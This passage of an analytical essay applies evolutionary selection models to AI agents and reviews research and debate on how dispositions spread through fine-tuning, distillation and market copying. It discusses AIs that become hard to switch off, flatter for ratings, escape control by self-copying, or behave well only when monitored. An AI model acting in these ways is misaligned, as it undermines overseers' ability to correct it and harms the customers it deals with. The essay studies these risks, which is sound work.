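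Laufer and colleagues identified several of these directions. Licences become more permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. Models that support many languages have descendants that support only English, and the documentation shrinks to about half its length. This evidence comes from descriptions people wrote of the models, so the 15% and 23% do not estimate e for behaviour such as stopping at a sales target. The descriptions still show that changes between generations can have a consistent direction, unlike the symmetric errors in the table above.

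Consistent changes to copies can matter more than selection. Suppose 5% of the copies of bounded-aim agents turn into maximizers each period, perhaps because developers fine-tune them on the transcripts of top sellers, and no copies change the other way. If the two types start with equal shares, the last term of the Price equation adds 2.4 percentage points to the maximizers' share, twice what a 5% growth advantage adds.

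Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four small models on mathematics and programming, then tested traits such as willingness to accept correction or shutdown, preference for gaining power, and truthfulness. When the models learned by imitating worked solutions, 18 of 60 measures shifted, using a margin of five percentage points. When the models practised on problems and received rewards for correct answers, only 3 shifted. The training method therefore greatly affects how much of a parent's character a descendant keeps. Penalizing a model for departing from its original behaviour also roughly halved the average drift from imitation in the two models on which this was tried.

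The drift from imitation went in both directions about equally often. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar spread among 213 fine-tuned versions of two models. Many behaved better or worse than their parent on safety measures, even when the training tasks were not necessarily harmful. Fine-tuning is thus a source of variation for selection as well as a way of copying, and developers can introduce that variation without intending to.

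### Training on another model's outputs

A developer without access to a model's weights can still train a different model on its answers. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. Developers usually use distillation to pass on skills, but it can also pass on dispositions.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a disposition similar to the one that separates a maximizer from a bounded-aim agent. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of an objective and another to avoid such harm. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller models on the answers that were correct. They then gave all the models a test in which an agent can advance its objective only at some risk to people.

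The teachers avoided harm in 25% and 56% of cases, a difference of 31 points. Students built on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, avoided it in 31% and 59%, a difference of 28 points. These students kept about 88% of the difference between their teachers, an e of 0.06. Students built on an IBM model kept 75%, an e of 0.13. These two kinds of student had the largest differences. With teachers built from a Mistral model, less of the disposition carried over, and students built on the IBM model showed little difference.

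This inheritance would be hard to notice by reading the answers. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the difference between the students shrank substantially but did not disappear.

The inherited trait can be even harder to see in the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The preference transferred only if teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. Tang and Yen's students came from different model families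 than their teachers, but they were trained on ordinary text, which may carry more signals that unrelated models share.

Inheritance through outputs is also erratic. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines how a tendency to delete things transfers from teacher to student. In one setting, the students deleted in 35.5% of cases on average, against a baseline of 1.2%, but training runs that differed only in random seed gave rates from about 9% to 60%.

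Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the owl experiment for ten generations, fitting every run on a single rented chip. They trained three teachers to prefer owls, and each generation learned from numbers the previous one had written. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation of students in 56% and the tenth in 21%. If every generation had lost the same proportion as the first, the tenth would have mentioned owls in only 0.3% of answers. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three teachers because unusually many of their outputs were usable, so other lineages might lose the trait sooner. Still, the preference for owls lasted through more generations than Yudkowsky allowed for the character of a company, even though training on numbers is one of the least faithful ways to copy an AI.

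When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions from the tenth-generation models, the models stopped mentioning owls, although measurements inside the network still detected the trait. Selection can't favour or penalize a trait while agents don't show it, but the trait may reappear when the instructions are restored.

Repeated copying rarely strengthens a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models on their predecessors' outputs over many cycles and tracked traits such as flattery and misanthropy. When each cycle started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 trials, a trait grew in only 12. Traits grew reliably only when each cycle continued from the last model and trained it to prefer its own recent answers.

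### A population of identical copies

Selection needs variation, and perfect copying doesn't produce any. If every agent in a population is the same, z doesn't vary, its covariance with fitness is zero, and selection can't change anything. Yudkowsky applied this point to self-copying nanodevices. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting the devices' building instructions, and the encryption could be designed so that a single wrong bit would scramble all of them. Copies would then be either exact or useless, so the devices could not evolve.

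With only a little variation, selection is still slow at first. If maximizers make up 1% of the population and have the same 5% advantage as before, their share rises by only 0.05 percentage points in one period, compared with 1.2 points when they make up half.

When the phone manufacturer puts one bounded-aim design on ten million handsets, selection can't favor one copy over another, however long they all run. Selection can act only on differences between that design and the designs on other manufacturers' phones. AI designs as a whole are far more varied, as the Hugging Face records show. Selection works best when people occasionally produce a new variant and copy it exactly in between. Firms can't copy their routines exactly, because the routines change whenever anyone copies them.

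### Files and running copies

A two-terabyte disk holds about thirty files the size of Qwen3-32B. To run the model, however, a computer has to load all 64 gigabytes into fast memory next to its processors, and it uses electricity for as long as the model works. Many conversations can share one loaded copy, but each needs additional memory for its text and additional processing time.

The number of running copies can therefore grow only as fast as the phone company can buy or rent computing power.

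Yudkowsky raised a related objection to evolution among nanodevices. He argued that they would multiply so fast that they would use up the available material after a few generations, and selection would then stop unless many of them kept dying to make room. The number of AI agents reaches a similar limit when all the available chips are in use. But an operator can stop one agent and start another on the same chip within minutes, so selection can continue even if the number of chips never grows.

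A chip shortage can also make selection harsher, as price cuts by rival companies can. If the shortage raises the cost of running an agent from $90 to $102 a day, the maximizer, which earns $105 a day, still covers its cost, but the bounded-aim agent, which earns $100, does not. Cheap copying would make this more likely, because the maximizer's owner could run a copy on every chip that became available without building or training anything.

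Chips have many other uses, so two kinds of sales agent would not determine chip prices by themselves. But any general chip shortage raises how much an agent must earn to stay in use.

### A maximizing company with bounded-aim agents

The phone company might maximize profit and still choose bounded-aim agents. Suppose the maximizer agent counts only the day's sales, and its constant pitching drives away customers, which costs the company $8 a day in lost contracts. After that loss, the maximizer is worth $97 a day to the company, while the bounded-aim agent is worth $100. If competition removes companies that choose less profitable agents, the remaining companies will be profit maximizers that use bounded-aim agents. The market selection hypothesis would be true of the companies, and bounded-aim agents would spread as a result.

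Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish a replicator, which gets copied, from an interactor, which deals with its surroundings as a unit and whose success determines how many copies of its replicators there will be. They treat routines as replicators and the firm as the interactor. A team inside a firm usually doesn't qualify as an interactor, because its survival depends on the firm's. The phone company's running copies are like such a team, because customers sign contracts with the company and its agents stop if it closes. So the company succeeds or fails in the market as a unit, and the rule of stopping at twenty sales is one of the things that spread or decline with it.

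The comparison fails if the agent's design also exists elsewhere. Hodgson and Knudsen require that a firm's routines very probably perish if the firm does. This may be true of instructions that the phone company wrote itself and kept private. But if it rents the agent from a developer who supplies a hundred other companies, its bankruptcy removes only its own running copies. The design's fitness then depends on all the companies that use it, so the success or failure of any one company has little effect.

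Selection between companies can also conflict with decisions inside them. A sales manager who sees only daily revenue would replace bounded-aim agents with maximizers, even if companies with bounded-aim agents keep more customers and grow faster.

The Price equation can show which effect is larger if its units are companies instead of running copies and z is the share of a company's agents that have bounded aims. Suppose two companies are the same size, and one has only bounded-aim agents while the other has only maximizers. In one quarter, the first company grows 3% more than the second, but its managers replace 5% of its bounded-aim agents with maximizers. The faster growth adds 0.7 points to the bounded-aim agents' overall share, and the replacements subtract 2.5 points. Their share falls from 50% to 48.2%, even though the company that relies on them grew faster. It would have held steady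 if the managers had replaced only about 1.5% of them.

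## Whether agents are copied because they earn more or because people choose them

An AI agent does not keep the money it earns. When a phone company runs agents, customers pay the company, and a manager decides how many copies of each agent to run next month. If she spends each agent's profit on more agents of the same kind, the agents that maximize profit multiply faster, but she doesn't have to spend it that way.

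Suppose the company runs 200 copies of each agent. Each maximizer makes a profit of $15 a day, or $3,000 in all, and each bounded-aim agent makes $10, or $2,000 in all. If every $100 of daily profit pays for one extra agent next month, the manager can add 50 agents.

| What the manager does with the profit | Maximizers next month | Bounded-aim agents next month | Maximizers' growth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
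| Spends each design's profit on more of that design | 230 | 220 | 4.5% |
| Splits the total equally | 225 | 225 | 0% |
| Spends everything on bounded-aim agents | 200 | 250 | −20% |

Copying follows earnings when a design gets more running copies because it earns more for its deployer, the person or company that runs it, and other differences between designs matter little. The agents earn the same amounts in all three rows, but copying follows earnings only in the first. The owners of a firm also decide how much profit to reinvest, but they seldom spend it on expanding a competitor, whereas a manager of AI agents can easily use one agent's profit to run more copies of its rival.

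Pilgrim and colleagues copied profitable agents automatically in their simulated market. They meant this to represent what principals, the people or companies that agents work for, do anyway: try different instructions, drop the agents that do poorly and copy those that do well. If most principals behave this way, it makes little difference that a person decides which agents to copy. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether principals do behave this way, and about what kind of agent would spread as a result.

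### Why competition might favour selfish agents

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people will have less control over the character of AI systems than they expect, because competition will determine which systems they keep. He began with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

He expects AI designs to vary because armies, companies and private users will each adapt agents to their own needs. A group of varied systems also usually makes more accurate decisions than a single system. Users will set different limits too. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might tell its agent to avoid getting caught breaking it.

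Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires only that each generation resemble the one before. Developers can copy an agent or modify it, and agents can imitate other agents. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the network designs, data and training environments that worked before.

Designs also differ in fitness. Accurate and efficient agents spread, but so do agents that only seem useful, for instance because they tell their owners what they want to hear. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in daily operations that switching it off would cause trouble. Operators will switch off the first more often, so systems like the second will become more common even if nobody wanted them to be hard to remove.

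He concludes from these conditions that competition will favour selfish agents. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, is selfish in this sense. Without intending to, it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

Hendrycks argues that competition favors selfish agents mainly because they have more options. An agent willing to break the law when it can get away with it can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and a few other things. It may seldom break the law, but doing so on a few profitable occasions is enough to put its owner ahead. Competitors then have to adopt similar agents or lose business. Some developers may still build altruistic agents, but Hendrycks expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

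The maximizer has the same advantage over the agent that stops at twenty sales, because it can also stop at twenty whenever that earns more. But extra options help only an agent that judges well when to use them. An agent that underestimates its chance of getting caught could cost its owner more than it brings in. Having those options may also change how other people treat the agent. A bank might refuse to deal with an agent that it knows would cheat for a large enough sum, and then the stricter agent would earn more.

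Hendrycks's argument also differs from the market selection hypothesis in its measure of success. An agent that is hard to switch off can stay in use even if its replacement would earn more. If many designs spread this way, selection will favour agents that are good at staying in use, which may not be the ones that maximize profit.

### Domesticated agents

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Many processes satisfy the conditions, so the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in what he calls a Darwinian space, whose dimensions measure how closely a process resembles standard cases of natural selection. One dimension is the fidelity of copying, and another is how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on chance.

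AI differs greatly from the standard cases of evolution in several ways. Organisms mostly inherit from one or two parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from many competitors at once and sometimes replace a whole design. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on another difference, the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which systems to keep.

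This makes AI development more like domestication, which biologists usually define by control over reproduction. Dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Yet people made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding.

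Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense that includes breeding when he argues that it applies to AI, but he predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release after GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Developers also generally try to weed out systems that deceive or seek power.

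A selfish agent that understood how developers choose agents might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich respond that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. To count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Their reply is reasonable for gradual evolution, but fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident, so a slight selfish tendency could appear without any earlier selection for it.

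Domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich stress. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army that wanted lethal AI systems would select for lethality while keeping full control over which systems it copied.

For the phone company, it matters more that an obedient agent can also be a maximizer, just as a racehorse obeys its rider and still runs as fast as it can. The sales agent that pitches upgrades all day might accept every correction and shut down when asked. So Boudry and Friederich could be right that breeding will not produce agents that want to dominate people, and bounded-aim agents could still disappear because they sell less.

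### Safety in a harsh market

Hendrycks doubts that people will stay in control mainly because of competition, so Boudry and Friederich looked at other risky technologies that developed in competitive markets. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline that neglects it can lose its business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

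Boudry and Friederich say this good outcome requires either that consumers want safety or that regulation and liability make neglecting it expensive. They also acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power for two reasons. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while general-purpose AI can fail in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand the inside of a large neural network.

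These examples show that safe designs can win in a competitive market, but not that managers resisted market pressure. Safety spread among airlines at least partly because unsafe airlines lost money, so the process Hendrycks fears worked in the public's favour. Restraint could spread among sales agents in the same way if pushy selling led to fines or lost customers, but aviation gives no reason to expect it to spread otherwise.

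### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two kinds of selection. In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control which agents reproduce. In ecosystem selection, copying depends on the environment and nobody sets the criteria.

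Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a classic case of ecosystem selection. Nobody tells the programs what to be good at, and some have evolved into parasites that exploit others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system that rewrites its own code, is harder to classify. It repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has a language model produce a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is still a form of breeding, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have descendants.

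Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding AI will go as smoothly as breeding animals. Farmers selected for things like the taste of milk, which have no effect on whether a cow can escape. Developers select for intelligence, which will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess programs for decades without making them any harder to control. The chess example is weak evidence about an agent that handles customers' accounts, because a chess program can only make chess moves, while such an agent can do more damage as it becomes more capable.

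### When anyone can be a breeder

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. When a model's weights are public, people can easily copy and modify it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", they write. Even if the original developer selects for docility, downstream platforms may select for holding users' attention or getting past filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack.

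Boudry replies that selection is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through their own choices, without a central programme and often without thinking about breeding. He adds that a variety of breeders should make it less likely that one type of AI takes over, since people have bred dogs in many directions. He accepts that someone may breed addictive or harmful agents, but compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In both cases, he argues, the harm comes from a human intention, such as making a profit, rather than from blind evolution.

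The argument from variety works best when breeders want different things. Suppose that many phone company owners disagree about agents that stop selling. Their views are spread evenly, from owners who would give up $20 a day per agent to have that restraint to owners who would pay $20 a day to avoid it. If a bounded-aim agent, which stops, earned as much as a maximizer, which doesn't, half the owners would choose each. But the maximizer earns $5 a day more, so only the 37.5% of owners who value restraint at more than $5 a day choose the bounded-aim agent.

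Both sides are partly right about this market. As Boudry expects, both designs stay in use because the owners disagree. But the owners all want to make money, the one interest they share, and this pushes them in the same direction, much as selection by an environment would. The companies that chose maximizers also have more money to reinvest, so the maximizers' share may keep rising after every owner has chosen.

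Dogs may be a misleading comparison here, because most people who keep a dog do not need it to earn anything. Dairy farmers need their cows to earn money, and thousands of them separately chose the same breed, the Holstein, which gives a lot of milk. Most dairy cows in the United States are Holsteins.

### What a breeder can see

Boudry published a condensed version of his essay in PNAS in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even when people stay in control of it. As AI systems become more complex, they argued, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without human help in experiments, which could allow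 breeding to turn into uncontrolled evolution. Because so much is at stake, they want regulators to follow the precautionary principle and act before they are certain.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that developers select on visible behaviour, but points out that breeders always have, choosing among dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He considers the precautionary principle one-sided because it ignores the harm of forgoing a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents. He expects some to get loose eventually and defenders to contain them much as they contain computer viruses.

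Selecting on visible behaviour could be a bigger problem with AI than it was for dog breeders, since a dog that bites usually leaves evidence. Suppose the phone company's manager listens to a sample of calls, drops any agent that pressures customers on them, and also compares the agents' revenue. The agents that do best on both measures are those that behave well on the calls she hears and apply pressure on the others. This can happen without any agent planning it, as long as the agents differ. For example, some might apply pressure only late at night, when she is not listening.

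Boudry denies that language models really deceive anyone. He argues that a model has nothing at stake because how well it deceives does not affect whether it is copied. This is doubtful when developers decide which versions to keep partly by sales or users' ratings. If flattering but false answers get better ratings, versions that give them are more likely to be kept, which is the kind of feedback loop he thinks is missing. His claim that such a model need not have any desire to survive is more plausible.

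Much of the disagreement about selfishness comes from definitions. Boudry and Friederich call an AI system that understands its own situation selfish if its unconditional goals include its own continued existence. The agent that pressures customers late at night has no such goal, so it is not selfish in their sense, but it is in Hendrycks's sense, because its design spreads at the customers' expense. The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao gave their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* the title *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, but Pilgrim and colleagues count them among those who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. Competition between maximizers and bounded-aim agents does not depend on selfishness either, because the manager's figures show which agent sold more, whatever its goals were.

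Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators to apply. They propose checking each system for five things: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its instructions, memory or tools persist, whether it has a way to produce variants, what selects among them, and what access it has to the outside world. Their examples of selection pressures include test scores, which people choose, and market performance, which nobody sets. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record which version descends from which. If companies matched these records with revenue, researchers could measure how closely copying follows earnings.

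### Chinese models in American companies

American companies that use Chinese models are a real example of many separate breeders. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer-service agent and called them very good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also used OpenAI's newest models, but less often, because faster and cheaper ones were available. Many startups have chosen Chinese models with downloadable weights for the same reasons, and because the models are easy to customize.

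These companies are breeders in Boudry's sense, since people at each one chose a model and adapted it. But the companies are in different businesses, yet made similar choices for similar reasons. Low cost and good performance both raise a company's profit, so copying probably follows earnings fairly closely here. Those earnings go to the companies that use the models, however, and a developer who gives weights away may receive nothing when another company runs a thousand copies.

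However, companies can easily write their own instructions or fine-tune their own versions of a model, so the agents built from one family of models can become more varied even as that family spreads.

Governments can change the selection criteria. Some American politicians consider Chinese models a security risk. If the government barred those models from federal contract work, a company with federal contracts would lose money by using a cheap Chinese model, and selection would favour a different one. But a company that has built its products around one model may find it hard to switch. A model that is slow and expensive to replace has the same advantage as Hendrycks's AI that nobody wants to switch off, even if its developers never intended this.

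Müller and colleagues want humans to keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". It is already too late for that with models that anyone can download. The Chinese developers cannot recall their weights, and the US government can restrict only some of the people who run them.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

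OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-4o, so unlike the developers of open models, it kept control over copying. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some preferred the older model's warmer style, and some had come to regard it as a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

GPT-4o returned because users had become attached to it and complained about its removal. Two years earlier, Hendrycks had suggested that an AI could improve its chances of survival by making people depend on it for their wellbeing, so that switching it off would have drastic consequences. Users' attachment gave GPT-4o this kind of protection without any need for the model to plan it.

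In January 2026 OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and in February it removed the model from ChatGPT again, although users also protested this time. Users' attachment had delayed the removal by about six months, but the decision remained OpenAI's, which supports Boudry's view that developers still control reproduction.

The case is weaker evidence on whether copying follows earnings. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, who could have cancelled their subscriptions, so revenue was probably one consideration. Once few people used the model, keeping it available brought in little revenue. A company that cared only about profit might have restored the model and later withdrawn it, but so might one that wanted to be kind to its users and later worried about their dependence.

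### A breeder who has to make a profit

Boudry counts making a profit as one human intention among others. But a manager who wants only profit and judges agents by last month's figures will keep and drop the same agents as a market with no managers in it. Calling her a breeder is accurate, but it doesn't help predict which agents will spread. Her choices will differ from the market outcome only if she uses information that isn't in the figures, or if she wants something besides profit and can afford it.

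A manager may be able to foresee costs. Suppose a company with 1,000 agents would earn an extra $1.8 million a year by using maximizers, but their pushy selling would bring a 10% chance each year of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $3 million a year, so a manager who knows the odds will choose bounded-aim agents before anyone has been fined. A manager who copies successful competitors will probably choose maximizers, because in a typical year nine out of ten companies that use them avoid the fine and look more profitable than companies that use bounded-aim agents. After five years, 59% still haven't been fined.

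Boudry and Friederich claim foresight as the main advantage of intelligent selection, and here it changes the result. But the manager can use foresight only if she knows about the 10%, and Müller and colleagues expect tests to miss rare, expensive failures like this one. If her tests find nothing wrong, she will choose the maximizer for the same reason everyone else does.

The manager might also prefer bounded-aim agents for their own sake, perhaps because she dislikes pressuring customers. At the original prices, the company makes a profit on each one, so it can keep using them if its owners accept a lower return. After the price cuts, each bounded-aim agent loses $2 a day, so a company with 1,000 of them loses $730,000 a year.

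How freely a company can choose agents for reasons other than their earnings therefore depends on how much money it has to spare. A company with few competitors or wide margins can choose agents for many reasons and keep them for years. One with thin margins can keep an agent that loses money only while somebody else covers the loss, as outside investors can in Blume and Easley's model.

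## How long selection takes, and what fast model releases do to it

A company with thin margins may drop a loss-making agent within a month. If both kinds of agent make money, the maximizers spread more slowly. The takeover time is the number of periods a favoured design takes to go from rare to nearly universal, for example from 1% of running copies to 99%.

### Calculating the takeover time

Suppose there is one maximizer for every 99 bounded-aim agents, so the odds are 1 to 99. If maximizers have a growth advantage, s, of 5%, the odds multiply by 1.05 each period, whether the total number of agents grows or shrinks. After t periods, the odds are (1/99) × 1.05^t.

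A share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. To get there, the odds have to multiply by 99 × 99, or 9,801. In general:

takeover time = ln(final odds / initial odds) / ln(1 + s)

With these numbers, selection takes 9.19/0.0488, or about 188 periods. The length of a period depends on how often someone decides which agents to copy.

| Growth advantage per decision | Decisions needed | If monthly | If weekly | If daily |
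|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 77 years | 18 years | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 188 | 16 years | 3.6 years | 6 months |
| 20% | 50 | 4 years | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 13 | 13 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |

Selection is easy to miss in its early stages. With a 5% advantage and monthly decisions, maximizers that start with 1% of the work have only 3% after two years and 16% after five. They need nearly eight years to reach half, and as long again to reach 99%. If they start with 0.1% instead, they reach each of these shares only 47 months later.

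The daily and weekly columns assume that each decision shifts the same proportion of the work, however often the manager decides. This is realistic if she reassigns existing work, for example with software that sends more calls each night to whichever agent sold more. The assumption is wrong if maximizers can multiply only by reinvesting their profits. A day's profit is about a thirtieth of a month's, so a 5% monthly advantage becomes about 0.16% a day, and the takeover still takes 16 years.

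### Why selection among firms is often too slow

If companies expanded or cut back once a year, a design with a 5% advantage would need 188 years to take over, and few industries stay the same for that long.

In *On the Historical Efficiency of Competition Between Organizational Populations*, Carroll and Harrison (1994) questioned the common assumption in organizational research that the mix of organizations at any time reflects underlying forces and not historical accident. They simulated competition between kinds of organization that never change, with founding and failure rates based on earlier studies of real industries. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the simulated industries took a very long time to settle, and the weaker kind often kept its place if it was established early.

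A weaker kind of organization can win if it arrives first. Each organization of the stronger kind puts more pressure on its competitors, but the weaker kind has enough members to put more pressure on the newcomers in total. The stronger kind grows for a while and then dies out. The takeover formula fails here because s is not constant. It starts out positive and becomes negative as the weaker kind fills the market.

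Something similar could protect an established AI agent if software suppliers built their tools around it and those tools worked badly with a new agent. It would not protect the phone company's agents with bounded aims from maximizers whose instructions differ by one sentence, since both can use the same tools.

### Luck that lasts

Selection also goes wrong when it rewards luck. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skill adds one point to a firm's performance, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount. In each period the worst 10% of firms close, and new firms with the same odds of being skilled replace them.

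In one version, each firm draws its luck when it opens and never redraws it. If luck follows a bell curve, the proportion of skilled firms rises and stays high. If luck is occasionally enormous, the proportion rises, then falls back toward half, and firms that have survived for 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived for 20.

This happens because the survival threshold keeps rising. When luck follows the extreme distribution in the simulation, 67% of the firms that score above 1 are skilled, because one point of skill helps a lot at that level. Among firms that score above 20, only 51% are skilled, because scoring that high takes so much luck that one more point of skill hardly matters.

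When Denrell and colleagues redrew each firm's luck every period, selection favoured skill under either distribution. They proved that this holds for any continuous distribution of luck. Redrawing luck means that a firm has to pass a new test each period, and the early tests, when the threshold is still moderate, remain informative about skill.

AI agents have an advantage here that firms lack, because a company can run many copies of one design at once. Suppose each agent's daily revenue has a standard deviation of $40. If the phone company runs one copy of each agent, the maximizer earns more on only 54% of days, even though it averages $5 more a day. With 200 copies of each, it earns more on 89% of days. The company can also assign calls at random, so that no agent keeps the best customers.

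But copies of a design can share the same luck. If a manufacturer launches an agent on a phone that becomes a bestseller, every copy benefits from the phone's popularity. Averaging over ten million handsets does not remove this effect, so the agent may appear to be good at generating sales for years.

Frequent decisions cause another problem when the consequences of an agent's behaviour take time to appear. Denrell and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which one technology gives constant returns and another starts badly but improves until its returns are higher. Firms that used the second technology tended to fail before it improved. The phone company has this problem if pushy selling drives customers away when their contracts end. With two-year contracts, many of the losses would appear only after a year or more. Software that shifted calls every night according to the day's sales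 could complete the takeover in six months, before most of the affected customers could leave.

### Copying within a release and redesign between releases

The takeover formula also assumes that the same two designs compete throughout. But AI developers keep replacing the models that agents run on, so it matters both how often companies decide which agents to copy and how often a new model replaces the old one.

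If the phone company decides monthly and replaces its model every six months, it makes six decisions per model. A 5% advantage at each decision multiplies the maximizers' odds by 1.05^6, or 1.34, so a share of 1% grows to 1.34%. If the company starts again with 1% maximizers each time it changes models, they lose that gain at every change and never exceed 1.34%, even over a century.

Replacing the model doesn't set the maximizers back if the next generation inherits from the winners. The company might copy its most successful instructions to the new model, or the developer might train the new model on transcripts from the agents that sold the most. Selection then continues from where it stopped, and the takeover still takes 188 decisions.

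The outcome is less obvious when, at every release, some companies start over with the original 1% of maximizers and the rest keep the mix they had.

| Companies that start over at each release | Highest share the maximizers ever reach |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| All | 1.34% |

While maximizers are rare, six monthly decisions raise their share by about a third. Restarts cancel that gain if about a quarter of the companies start over at each release. If more companies start over, maximizers stay a small minority however many releases there are.

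A company can start over without intending to when it changes models. It can keep an agent's instructions because they are text, though the same words may work differently on the new model. A limit the company trained into the old model's weights is harder to move. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models, so a customer who wants the same behaviour afterwards has to recreate it on another model.

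### How long models stay in use

Developers' records give an idea of how fast the second clock runs. Anthropic launched new Claude models on fifteen dates between August 5, 2025 and October 7, 2026, or about once a month, according to its *Release notes*. The models vary in size, so a customer would not switch at every launch. Within the Opus line, new versions came 42 to 111 days apart, with a median of 65 days.

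Customers can keep using an old version for some time after its successor appears. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eleven models with a date in their names that the company retired in 2025 and 2026. They were retired 12 to 25 months after those dates, with a median of 14. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and its GPT-4.1 will have been available for 20 and 21 months when they shut down in December 2026 and January 2027.

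| Model | Released | Next version of the same model | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14 weeks later | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 16 weeks later | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20 weeks later | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10 weeks later | January 2027 | 14 months |

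The interval between model releases can be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, at the same basic price, according to its *Changelog*.

A company that always moves to the newest version therefore makes between two and five monthly decisions per model, and one that waits until the shutdown makes twelve or more. A 5% advantage doesn't matter much in either case, since even fourteen monthly decisions only raise the maximizers' share from 1% to 2%. With nightly decisions, their share rises from 1% to 46% in three months, and fourteen months are more than enough for them to take over completely. Fast copying can therefore have a large effect before the next release, even at the current pace, provided each nightly decision really carries the 5% advantage.

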